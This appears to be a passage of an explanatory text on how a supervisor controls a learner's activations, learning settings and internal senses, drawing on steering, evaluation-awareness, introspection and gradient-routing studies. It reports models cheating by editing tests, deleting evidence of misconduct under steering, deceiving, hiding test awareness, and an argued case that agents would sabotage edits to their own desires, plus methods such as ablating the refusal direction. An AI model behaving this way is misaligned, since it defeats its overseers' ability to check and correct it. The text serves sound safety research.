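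When the model next runs, the supervisor changes the activations h at that layer, usually at every token:

h̃ = h + λv

The strength λ sets how far the activation moves along v. A positive λ adds flattery and a negative one suppresses it. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and a λ of −0.5 changes an activation of (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4).

A λ of −10 would turn the same activation into (−17.5, 4). The later layers never received anything like that in training, and their output becomes incoherent. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) pushed Claude models along directions for single words while asking whether they noticed anything. At high strengths, the word dominated the answer. A model pushed toward "vegetables" answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and stronger pushes often produced garbled text. If λ is too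 small, it has no effect. The useful range differs from model to model and even from word to word, so researchers mostly find it by trial and error.

The difference v also contains everything else that separates the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers happen to be longer, subtracting v will also shorten the model's answers. Even a carefully made vector can have effects that its label doesn't suggest. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the model GPT-OSS-20b with flattery-related features made it more likely to recognise tests, by about as much as steering with scheming-related features did.

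*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two small Google models. Each method tried to bring a given concept into the model's answers. A language model scored how clearly the concept came through, from 0 to 2, and other tests covered fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No steering method brought out the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage overall. For instance, one method raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points but lowered its normalised scores for everything else by an average of 0.12. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. When the prompts were in languages other than English, steering often still worked, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

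A supervisor can't adjust the strength of a prompt, and a model can refuse to follow it. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, instead steers with a decoder, a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. The supervisor chooses a question and a desired answer, then works backwards through the decoder to find how the first model must change for the decoder to give that answer. Pan used this method to get harmful answers from a model whose safety training had withstood prompting. When used to make a model express love for the Golden Gate Bridge, the method also produced more fluent text than adding a fixed vector did.

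### Persona vectors and steering during training

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the recipe above to character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process carries out the remaining steps, including taking the difference between the two averages. The supervisor can then use the vector to monitor the trait, as with a probe, or suppress the trait by adding the vector with a negative strength.

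Suppression is useful because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can accidentally change a model's character. The obvious remedy is to subtract the trait's vector afterwards. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the unwanted trait's vector during training, which seems counterproductive.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose a model's activations have a flattery level of 1, but the model would fit its flattering training examples best at a level of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the supervisor instead uses the vector to add 4 during training, the model already fits the examples, so training doesn't push the weights towards flattery. When the supervisor removes the vector after training, the level returns to 1. Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector during training limited the change in character and harmed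 the model's general abilities less than subtracting it afterwards.

The method depends on the vector v containing the unwanted trait and little else. If v also contained something the examples were meant to teach, such as a friendly tone, the model should fail to learn that too.

### Changes that stay

Steering lasts only while the supervisor keeps adding the vector, whereas a change to the weights persists, including in later copies of the weights. The two can have exactly the same effect while the model runs, because the supervisor can store λv in the network as a fixed bias, which the network then adds on every input. Anyone who knows the bias can undo the change by subtracting it.

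Other edits destroy information. To remove a direction r (a vector of length 1) altogether, the supervisor computes

h̃ = h − (h·r) r

If r is (1, 0), removing an activation's component along r turns both (3, 4) and (5, 4) into (0, 4), so the original activation can't be recovered from the result. Engineers can also build this operation into the weights, and they often use it to remove the direction that makes a model refuse requests. Restoring the refusals reliably requires a saved copy of the old weights.

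Fine-tuning is the most common lasting change, and the hardest to describe, since it can change every weight slightly. The supervisor chooses the examples, and the training process determines which weights change, unless the supervisor restricts which ones an update can reach. Restoring a copy saved before the edit undoes it, but also discards everything the model has learned since, so the loss grows with further training.

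Steering is usually the better choice for an experiment because the supervisor can run the same prompt on the same weights, with and without the vector, and compare the results.

### Hiding the test from the model

Developers have used this comparison to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Models often don't mention this recognition, which is called evaluation awareness. In audits of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, and in most of those turns the signs appeared only in the activations. In real coding sessions the figure was about 0.3 per cent.

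Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a developer's report on its tests of a model, described an attempt to suppress this awareness. The researchers picked 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one saying that the AI is being tested and one saying that it is talking to a user. The researchers then steered the model against each direction.

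The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which the model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested less often. Some of them also made it misbehave:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, no steering | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, awareness suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
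|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Anthropic also steered against ten random features with the same strength, to check whether any steering this strong would make the model misbehave. The model did nothing wrong in the honeypots. This is decent evidence that the content of the original directions mattered, but it doesn't show that they contained only evaluation awareness. A direction that also carried some concern for ethics would give the same result, although the prompts behind the four pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

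One transcript is hard to interpret. The model could delete files that proved misconduct. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. With steering, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. It may have stopped suspecting a test, or the steering may have made it worse at thinking.

This second possibility became a bigger problem in 2026. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, using three directions at a tenth of the typical activation size, roughly the highest strength possible before the model's output became strange. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with misuse, and stayed below the unsteered rates of two earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the same test on 200 scenarios, in which steering at the same strength measurably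 degraded the output for every direction. Control vectors made from sentences about topics such as trains also increased misbehaviour, though by less. The steered model deceived more and omitted important facts more often. It often identified a problem in its reasoning and then ignored it in its answer, which might reflect a loss of either honesty or coherence.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may also remove something it needs in real use. Requests that look like tests often do so because they are suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's suggestion that considering whether it is in a test may be part of how that model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this when real criminals use it, and the steered model would look worse than the one people actually use. Steering can also leave the model looking better than it is. Mowshowitz notes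 that, at least by some measures, it made Opus 4.6 talk less about tests without much reducing its unspoken awareness of them, so the model may still have behaved better than it would in real use.

A supervisor could also tell the model that this is not a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to react to evaluations by producing a marker. A line in its instructions denying that this was an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, a larger reduction than the best steering vectors achieved. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The denial might not work on a model that expects its testers to lie.

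Awareness improves behaviour only in some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites work in which awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and other work in which models trained on documents about evaluation design scored as safer but never mentioned a test. Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), which relied on readings of activations, describes cases where the model apparently thought its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Suppressing awareness in those cases might have improved its behaviour.

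### Can the target notice?

These tests would be harder to trust if the model could tell that somebody was altering its activations. Lindsey tested whether models could tell by informing them that researchers might inject a thought, then asking on each trial whether they detected one and what it was about. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. On some trials, he added the result to the model's activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something before it mentioned the word, named the concept correctly, and gave a coherent answer.

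Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often.

A model can sometimes notice an injected concept, but it usually doesn't, even with a warning. Without a warning, it notices much less often. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Pushing against a word's direction, as the tests of evaluation awareness do, was about as noticeable as pushing along it if the push was strong enough, but the model then named words with no apparent connection to the original word.

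Injection can also mislead a model about its own past behaviour. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations from before that response, the model accepted the word as its own and intended. A supervisor that steers a model therefore can't treat the model's explanation of its behaviour as independent evidence.

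Two follow-ups found similar abilities in models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Both detected a substantial share of the injections, and neither reported one in its control trials (30 for one model, 50 for the other), but they often named the wrong concept. This suggests that detecting an injection and identifying the concept are separate abilities.

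*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced them to different parts of the network in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of features makes the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects a thought. An injection activates other features in the layers just after it, and these switch off the "no" features. Before its training as an assistant, the model had no such mechanism. It claimed to detect a thought in 42 per cent of trials without an injection, and about as often with one.

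Two lasting edits made the assistant much better at noticing tampering. Removing the direction for refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The researchers think that models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse requests. A trained bias vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that were not in its training data, without increasing false alarms. The low detection rates in ordinary models are therefore weak evidence of what a model could do if somebody trained it to detect tampering, or if ordinary training happened to have that effect. A supervisor that relies on secret steering should probably test whether each new model can detect it.

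People who use a steered model have even less chance of noticing, since they see only its answers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter requests to Claude Fable 5 and steer the model without telling the user, to keep it from helping to develop rival frontier models. The reaction was so negative that the company changed this within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Requests that trigger the safeguard now visibly go to an older model.

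### Writing values into the part that scores plans

Steering would be easier if a system had one component that determined its goals. Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who works on AI alignment, has proposed building AI agents this way. Many reinforcement learners have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Herd suggests that human preferences come largely from a similar critic in the dopamine system, and that it can attach value even to abstract ideas such as freedom. In an agent with this design, a supervisor could get the agent to think about human flourishing, see which concepts become active, and increase the weights that connect them to the critic.

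Suppose a simulated dog imagines the results of its plans before it acts, and its critic scores each plan by adding up the weights of the concepts in those results. "Chasing something" has a weight of 3 and "owner is pleased" has a weight of 1. The dog chases the postman, because that plan scores 3 and fetching the newspaper scores 1. If the supervisor raises the weight of "owner is pleased" to 5, the dog fetches the newspaper, and it will also choose other plans that it expects to please its owner, including ones it has never tried. To teach the same preference with treats, the supervisor would have to reward the dog in many situations and would still have to guess what it had learned.

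The proposal works only if the agent chooses by imagining outcomes and having the critic score them. Habits skip that step, so the dog might keep chasing the postman for a while. Opponents also point out that what excites a person's reward system is not the same as what the person wants. Heroin would excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people plan their lives so as never to try it. Herd replies that the critic still contributes to that decision, because it also scores the imagined misery of addiction. But it can do so only if the person thinks of the misery, which depends on other parts of the brain.

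The concepts also have to mean what the supervisor thinks they mean. If the dog's concept of a pleased owner is actually a concept of a smiling face, the edit will produce a dog that does whatever makes people smile. Finding the right concept is the same problem as finding the right direction for steering, and the critic doesn't solve it. Later learning could change the weights again, as it changed the entry written into the Q-table. A critic that assigns value to ideas also has to distinguish plans from daydreams, or the agent could satisfy itself by merely imagining freedom. Herd thinks a critic could learn this distinction easily. Herd doesn't claim that the method would solve alignment, since somebody would still have to decide what to write.

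Current language models mostly don't have the architecture this needs. A chatbot computes the next token directly from its activations, and no separate part scores its plans before it acts. Some training methods use a critic to improve the training signal, but developers leave it out of the finished product, so editing it after training wouldn't change the model's behavior. A language model that weighs options presumably represents how good each one seems, but a supervisor would have to find that representation before editing it. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero come closer, because they search through possible moves and compare them using a learned estimate of value. But that estimate is only the chance of winning from a given position, and it contains no weight on human flourishing that a supervisor could increase.

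## What can a supervisor do by changing how the target learns?

A supervisor that controls a target's learning parameters can decide how much each experience changes it, how far ahead it looks, and how often it tries something new. In a neural network, the supervisor can also decide which weights learn from which data, and later delete those weights. This can remove unwanted behaviour without anyone having to find where the network stores it, but the network usually performs somewhat worse afterwards.

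Changing a learning parameter leaves the Q-table or the weights as they are. It changes what the next experience does to them.

### The learning rate

The Q-learning rule multiplies every reward by the learning rate α, so setting α to 0 stops rewards from changing the Q-table. For example, the entry for fetching stays the same whether the treat is worth 4 or 4 million.

Changing how a target learns can protect it from bad lessons. Suppose a stranger gives the simulated dog treats for barking at night. If the supervisor sets α to 0 while the stranger is there, the dog collects the treats but its entry for barking doesn't change. It also won't learn useful things during that time, such as where somebody has moved its water bowl. Most AI models are always in this position. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that these models learn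 essentially nothing after deployment, and that human experts have to retrain them when the world changes.

A high learning rate lets the supervisor correct mistakes quickly, but it also makes the target overreact to accidents. Say the entry for fetching is 4, the entry for barking is 3, and the trainer runs out of treats once at the end of an episode. If α is 0.1, the entry for fetching falls to 3.6 and the dog still prefers to fetch. If α is 0.5, the entry falls to 2 and the dog starts barking. Any α above 0.25 would reverse the preference.

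Two dogs with the same Q-table and different learning rates behave identically until the next treat, so a supervisor can't tell from their current behaviour how they will respond to training. In *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics*, Wang (2026) edited a neural network that classifies text, preserving its outputs on a set of current examples but strengthening its answers on older ones. After 32 more training updates, the edit had gained five correct predictions if the training used only new examples, and none if it also repeated old ones. The effect is small, but the network and the edit were the same in both cases.

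### The discount factor

Suppose a dog can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 in twenty steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.22, so the dog waits. With a γ of 0.8, it is worth about 0.12, so the dog takes the 1. The rewards and the dog's knowledge of the world are the same in both cases. The dog's choice changes at a γ of about 0.89.

A dog that plans by adding up future rewards would change its choice as soon as the supervisor changed the discount γ. A Q-learner would take longer, because its table entries were learned with the old discount. It would have to revisit the states along the way before the new γ affected its choice.

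Lowering γ gives a target less reason to make long preparations of any kind, including ones the supervisor would dislike, such as hiding food or resisting a later shutdown. In the experiment with simulated dogs, people also found short-sighted learners easier to train. But γ applies to every goal, so a dog that won't wait twenty steps to steal a sausage also won't walk twenty steps to fetch a ball. The supervisor can make up for this by adding rewards along the route to the ball if it knows the route.

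### The exploration rate

A supervisor can't reward an action the target never tries. If the exploration rate ε is 0 and barking earns 1 every time, a dog whose entry for barking is the highest will bark forever, even if fetching would earn 2. The supervisor can make the dog try fetching by raising ε, without offering it anything.

Exploration is dangerous where one mistake can do serious harm. On a narrow wall that takes twenty steps to cross, a dog with an ε of 0.1 has only a 12 per cent chance of crossing without a random step. With an ε of 0.01, the chance is 82 per cent. So instead of keeping ε fixed, a supervisor might lower it on the wall and raise it on the lawn. Setting ε to 0 everywhere would make the dog predictable, but the dog would never discover that any of its low entries were wrong.

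Neural networks often choose actions at random with learned probabilities, so there may be no ε to set. *Entropy-Aware Model Initialization for Effective Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common alternative, adding an entropy term to the training objective. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the available actions. The supervisor sets the term's weight, and a larger weight keeps the learner trying a wider range of actions.

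### Settings in the brain

Animal brains may adjust similar settings as they learn. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators, chemicals that affect large numbers of neurons at once, correspond to four quantities in reinforcement learning:

| Neuromodulator | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | Signals the difference between expected and actual reward |
| Serotonin | Sets the discount factor |
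| Noradrenaline | Sets how random the choice of action is |
| Acetylcholine | Sets the learning rate |

Dopamine's role has the most support and was already well established in 2002. The evidence on serotonin is mixed. Katsuhiko Miyazaki, Doya and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice waited longer for a delayed reward when the researchers stimulated their serotonin neurons, which fits the proposal. But in 2018 Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues found that stimulating these neurons changed how fast mice learned, a setting Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan have argued that acetylcholine and noradrenaline signal two kinds of uncertainty, and both kinds should affect the speed of learning. Pairing each chemical with one setting therefore looks too simple, although the broader idea that neuromodulators adjust learning remains influential.

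### The learning rule as a demon

We can think of the learning algorithm as a supervisor with internal access. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, divides a reinforcement learner that plans ahead into an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The agent starts with no desires. The demon compares the reward signal with the agent's judgment of how well its desires are fulfilled. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon makes the agent desire that outcome less. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows crude rules, such as adjusting the agent's desire for whatever it was thinking about at the time.

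The agent and the demon together tend to maximise reward, but the agent alone pursues whatever the demon has made desirable so far, which may not include reward. Suppose a child learns that sweets bring a reward of 4, and the demon raises the desire for sweets to 4. Later the child learns that sweets work by causing certain signals in the brain. The idea of these signals predicts the reward equally well, but the child's prediction was already correct, so the error is 4 − 4 = 0. The demon therefore changes nothing, and the child goes on wanting sweets. Byrnes thinks people usually want reward for its own sake to some extent, but also care about other things.

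Setting the learning rate to 0 stops the demon. The agent keeps its current desires and acts on them, even if the supervisor later changes every reward. Freezing learning to prevent bad influences therefore also preserves any bad desires the agent already has.

An agent that knows about the demon can also have desires about it. Byrnes expects such an agent to sabotage the demon by default, because further edits threaten what the agent currently wants. Most people would similarly object to gradually ceasing to love their children, though they don't mind if their taste in ice cream changes. A supervisor that could read the agent's concepts might get it to approve of the edits instead, by finding its concept of "the demon continuing to edit" and making that highly desirable. Byrnes offers no experimental evidence for any of this, and the proposal depends on finding the right concept, which was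 also the obstacle to writing values into a critic.

### Teaching a learner to learn

In most artificial systems, a person or another program chooses the learning parameters. According to the survey by Bignold and colleagues, an adviser can change a reinforcement learner's rewards, but can also give it better starting values, change which states or actions it distinguishes, guide its exploration, or modify its policy. Some advisers do this once, before training starts, and others intervene during training.

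In *Teaching to Learn*, Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2020) argue that a teacher who can't change how a student learns may have to manipulate the student. In the earlier example of ridge regression, a student whose setting λ is 1 would infer a slope of 1 from the real point (1, 2), so the teacher shows it the false point (1, 4), from which it learns the right slope, 2. They measure manipulation by the distance between the model the teacher wants and the one the student would infer from the real data alone. In this example the two slopes are 2 and 1, so the distance is 1.

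If the teacher can change λ to 0, the student infers a slope of 2 from the real point and the distance is 0. The change also helps the student when the teacher is absent. Given a new point at (1, 6), it infers a slope of 6, while the old student would have inferred 3.

Çelikok and colleagues prove that if the student can never reach a suitable inner state, the teacher must either manipulate it or accept a worse model than it could have had. This follows almost directly from their definition of manipulation. They also prove that if the student can reach such a state with some probability, and the teacher can observe the student's state, some way of teaching succeeds with that probability without manipulation. The teacher doesn't need write access for this. In their main example, a program helps a user choose variables for a statistical model, and it can hide misleading variables or explain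 why they are misleading. The explanation changes how the user handles later data.

### Learning how to learn

A program can also tune learning parameters. Suppose a student's estimate is 5, the correct answer is 2, and each lesson moves the estimate to 5 − 3α. The squared error after the lesson is then (3 − 3α)². When α is 0.1, the slope of this error with respect to α is −16.2, so a higher α would reduce the error. An outer program that subtracts 0.01 times the slope from α raises it to 0.262, and the next lesson has more effect. This slope is called a meta-gradient because it measures how changing the learning process would affect what is learned. In 2018 Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver used meta-gradients to adjust an agent's discount factor while it learned to play Atari games.

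Later methods replaced more of the learning rule. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a meta-network produces the target for the agent's predictions, replacing a formula such as r + γ max Q(s′,·). The agent makes a few updates, a second measure scores the result, and the meta-gradient adjusts the meta-network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) learned a whole update rule from toy problems, and agents that used it performed non-trivially on Atari games.

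Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. They trained a population of agents, each in its own environment, with one meta-network setting the updates for all of them. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in other sets of games that the meta-network had not been trained on. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, did well in new ones. Across these tests, the rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules.

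A learned rule is harder for a supervisor to adjust than a hand-designed one. An engineer knows what γ does and can lower it to make the agent more short-sighted. The discovered rule is a neural network, and the agents that use it make predictions whose meaning nobody chose in advance. The researchers analysed these predictions and found that some concerned upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future actions would be. A supervisor would have to do this kind of analysis before adjusting the rule.

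A learned rule can also help one agent influence another. The rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) adjusts an agent's strategy after each match of a repeated game. It uses the agent's own payoffs and experience, including how often the opponent chose each action. The outer program therefore has internal access to its own agent but only external access to the opponent. The harvester that learned to pay for cleaning, by contrast, needed information about the other agent's policy.

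Dupoux and colleagues propose giving the learner its own controller. Their design has a System A, which learns by observing, a System B, which learns by acting, and a System M, which decides when to use each and which data to learn from. A toddler with a new toy makes this kind of choice when deciding whether to play with it at random or watch another child use it. For AI models, engineers currently make these choices. The proposal is a roadmap and doesn't include a working system. If it succeeded, engineers would lose control that they now have by default, unless they could supervise System M.

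### Choosing where learning goes

A learning rate for the whole network determines how much an experience changes it, but not where. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, controls both. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list with one number for each weight that says how to change that weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies these numbers by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, each weight w changes as follows:

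w ← w − η m g

Here g is the gradient for that weight, η is the learning rate, and m is the mask. If m is 1, the example updates the weight as usual, and if m is 0, the example leaves it unchanged. The supervisor can let unwanted examples change only a small set of weights, then set those weights to 0 after training.

Throwing away unwanted examples doesn't fully work, because a supervisor rarely catches all of them. Suppose a dog's tendency to steal sausages is w₁ + w₂, and every successful theft pushes the sum towards 1. If the supervisor ignores the thefts it catches, the ones it misses still push the sum to 1. Suppose instead that it lets the thefts it catches change only w₂. If w₂ reaches 1 while w₁ is still 0, the sum is already 1, so the thefts it misses don't change w₁ either. Setting w₂ to 0 then removes the whole tendency. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is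 less complete in practice, because examples that the supervisor misses early on can change w₁ before w₂ has changed.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on an agent in a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost. The supervisor wanted the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but could see which one it had reached in only some episodes. The agent could tell in advance which squares the supervisor could see. Trained with ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor could see it, and to go to a nearby ghost otherwise. With gradient routing, the two behaviours developed in separate parts of the network, and the researchers kept the part that led the agent to the diamond. When the supervisor could see 5 per cent of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

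The method harmed general performance more in language models. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to chosen parts of the network. Deleting those parts damaged predictions of ordinary text even more than predictions of text about dangerous biology. Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers also retrained the model on two virology texts, its error was still 0.182 higher on the dangerous material and 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

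### Removing knowledge

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by also training the model to work without the removable weights. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology:

| Training data | Removable weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | Learn | Don't change |
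| Most other articles, which may contain some biology | Learn | Learn |
| A random tenth of the other articles | Off, so don't change | Learn |

At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles. It needed 92 million tokens of retraining on biology to match an ordinary model's knowledge of the subject, while a model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million. However, the resulting model learned general knowledge as if it had 5 or 6 per cent less computing power.

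In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaked outside the removable weights. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories that included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the removable weights, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

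Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Filtering the data instead would require training a separate model for each version. With complete labels, the modular model closely matched those separate models, and so did a simpler method that trains small add-ons for a shared model. When half the labels were missing, the modular method removed more knowledge than the other two. With its modules off, the model was only as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for the other methods. The modules made the active part of the network slightly larger but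 needed no extra training computation.

### Removing behaviour that a monitor misses

Routing is also an alternative to punishment. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the program that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor could detect when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but it could not detect any other kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped doing it. Instead, in about 26 per cent of attempts, it deleted the test's rule that each number must be used exactly once, which the monitor did not detect.

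Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to choose which weights to update. When the monitor caught a cheat, training changed only the removable weights, by twice the usual amount. Without the doubling, the model would have learned less from the caught cheats, which would have worked like a hidden penalty. During training the model cheated openly in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable weights, it cheated in 1.6 per cent, below the 4.7 per cent from before this training. It also solved more puzzles honestly, by 16 or 19 percentage points depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

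The model didn't learn the undetected cheats, probably because the detected one already earned full reward, so the model had nothing to gain by trying others. Without routing, every example could change both sets of weights, and the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after weights were deleted. Adding a steering vector for cheating during training, the method used with persona vectors, reduced but didn't eliminate cheating, and the model solved fewer puzzles.

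The method often reduces the model's skill at the task somewhat, because the model can store useful abilities in the weights that the supervisor later deletes. In tests on a much smaller model, the method often led to worse task performance than training with penalties. It can also fail completely, as in one sorting task where the model cheated so consistently that it never produced an honest answer for training to reward. A penalty helped slightly there because it made cheating less rewarding. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to backfire, so their results don't show how often penalties backfire in ordinary training.

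A supervisor that uses gradient routing decides in advance where the unwanted learning will go, so it doesn't have to read the network. But it has to recognise at least some of the unwanted examples during training, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method. For each example that the supervisor recognises, it can mask every weight so that the network learns nothing from the example, or confine the learning to weights that it can later delete or switch off. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether their modules would stay separate during the further training that developers usually use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant.

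## What follows from controlling what the target senses about itself?

A supervisor that controls a target's internal senses can change what the target finds rewarding without changing anything outside it. If the supervisor makes a hungry learner's energy gauge read "full", food stops being a reward and can become a punishment, so the learner may starve even when food is available. Most of the evidence comes from theory and small simulations. Current language models don't seem to have internal senses of this kind, although researchers have given some of them text-based imitations.

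### How hunger sets the value of food

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what each outcome is worth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive the reward from the learner's body. (Homeostasis is the process of keeping quantities such as body temperature within narrow limits.) The internal state H lists the current level of each quantity, and the set point H* lists the ideal levels. The drive D measures the distance between them:

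D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The numbers n and m set the shape of the drive. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With one quantity and both n and m set to 1, the drive is |H* − H|. Suppose a dog's ideal energy level is 10 and its current level is 6, so its drive is 4. Food worth 2 raises the level to 8 and reduces the drive to 2, so the reward is 2. Food worth 4 gives a reward of 4, but food worth 10 raises the level to 16 and the drive to 6, so the reward is −2.

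In this simple version, a small meal gives a starving dog no more reward than a slightly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, food that raises the level by 2 gives a reward of 12 when the level is 6, and 28 when it is 2. Other needs then also affect the reward. If the dog at level 6 is also 4 short of water, the reward for the same food falls from 12 to about 6.1. A supervisor could therefore reduce the dog's appetite by making it feel thirsty, without altering its hunger signal.

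A learner that maximises this reward also keeps its body close to the set point. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives, the discounted total reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The learner can't change D₀, so among routes that end at the set point, the one with the most reward has the smallest total of discounted deviations. This holds only if the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose one dog's drive goes from 4 to 2 to 0 and stays there, while another's goes from 4 up to 6, then to 2 and 0. Without discounting, both earn 4, because the loss and gain from the detour cancel, as they did with potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, the first dog earns 3.8 and the second 3.22.

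### When the reading is wrong

Suppose a supervisor makes the dog's energy gauge read 10, its set point, when the true level is 6. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate food's effect from its taste, so the reward doesn't have to wait for digestion. The dog tastes food worth 2 and expects its energy to reach 12. In the simple version of the drive, the expected distance from the set point rises from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. The dog learns to avoid the food while its real energy keeps falling.

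The supervisor hasn't changed the food or any other external reward. It could have got the same result by moving the set point from 10 to 6, because only the difference between the set point and the reading matters. If the learner instead compared readings before and after each meal, a gauge stuck at 10 would give every meal a reward of 0, and the learner would learn that food does nothing.

A gauge that reads too low causes overeating. If it reads 2 when the true level is 10, the dog eats four meals worth 2 each and ends up at 18. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to its reward. When the drive is the squared distance from the set point, this bonus has the same effect as a gauge that reads too low by T/(2K). For food worth 2 with a bonus of 8, the equivalent gauge error is 2 units. A full dog would normally get a reward of −4 for eating this food, but either the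 bonus or the faulty gauge raises the reward to 4.

A trainer with delicious treats can therefore do some of what a supervisor who controls the gauge can. An observer that sees only one size of meal can't distinguish the two causes. Varying the size would help, because the equivalent gauge error depends on K.

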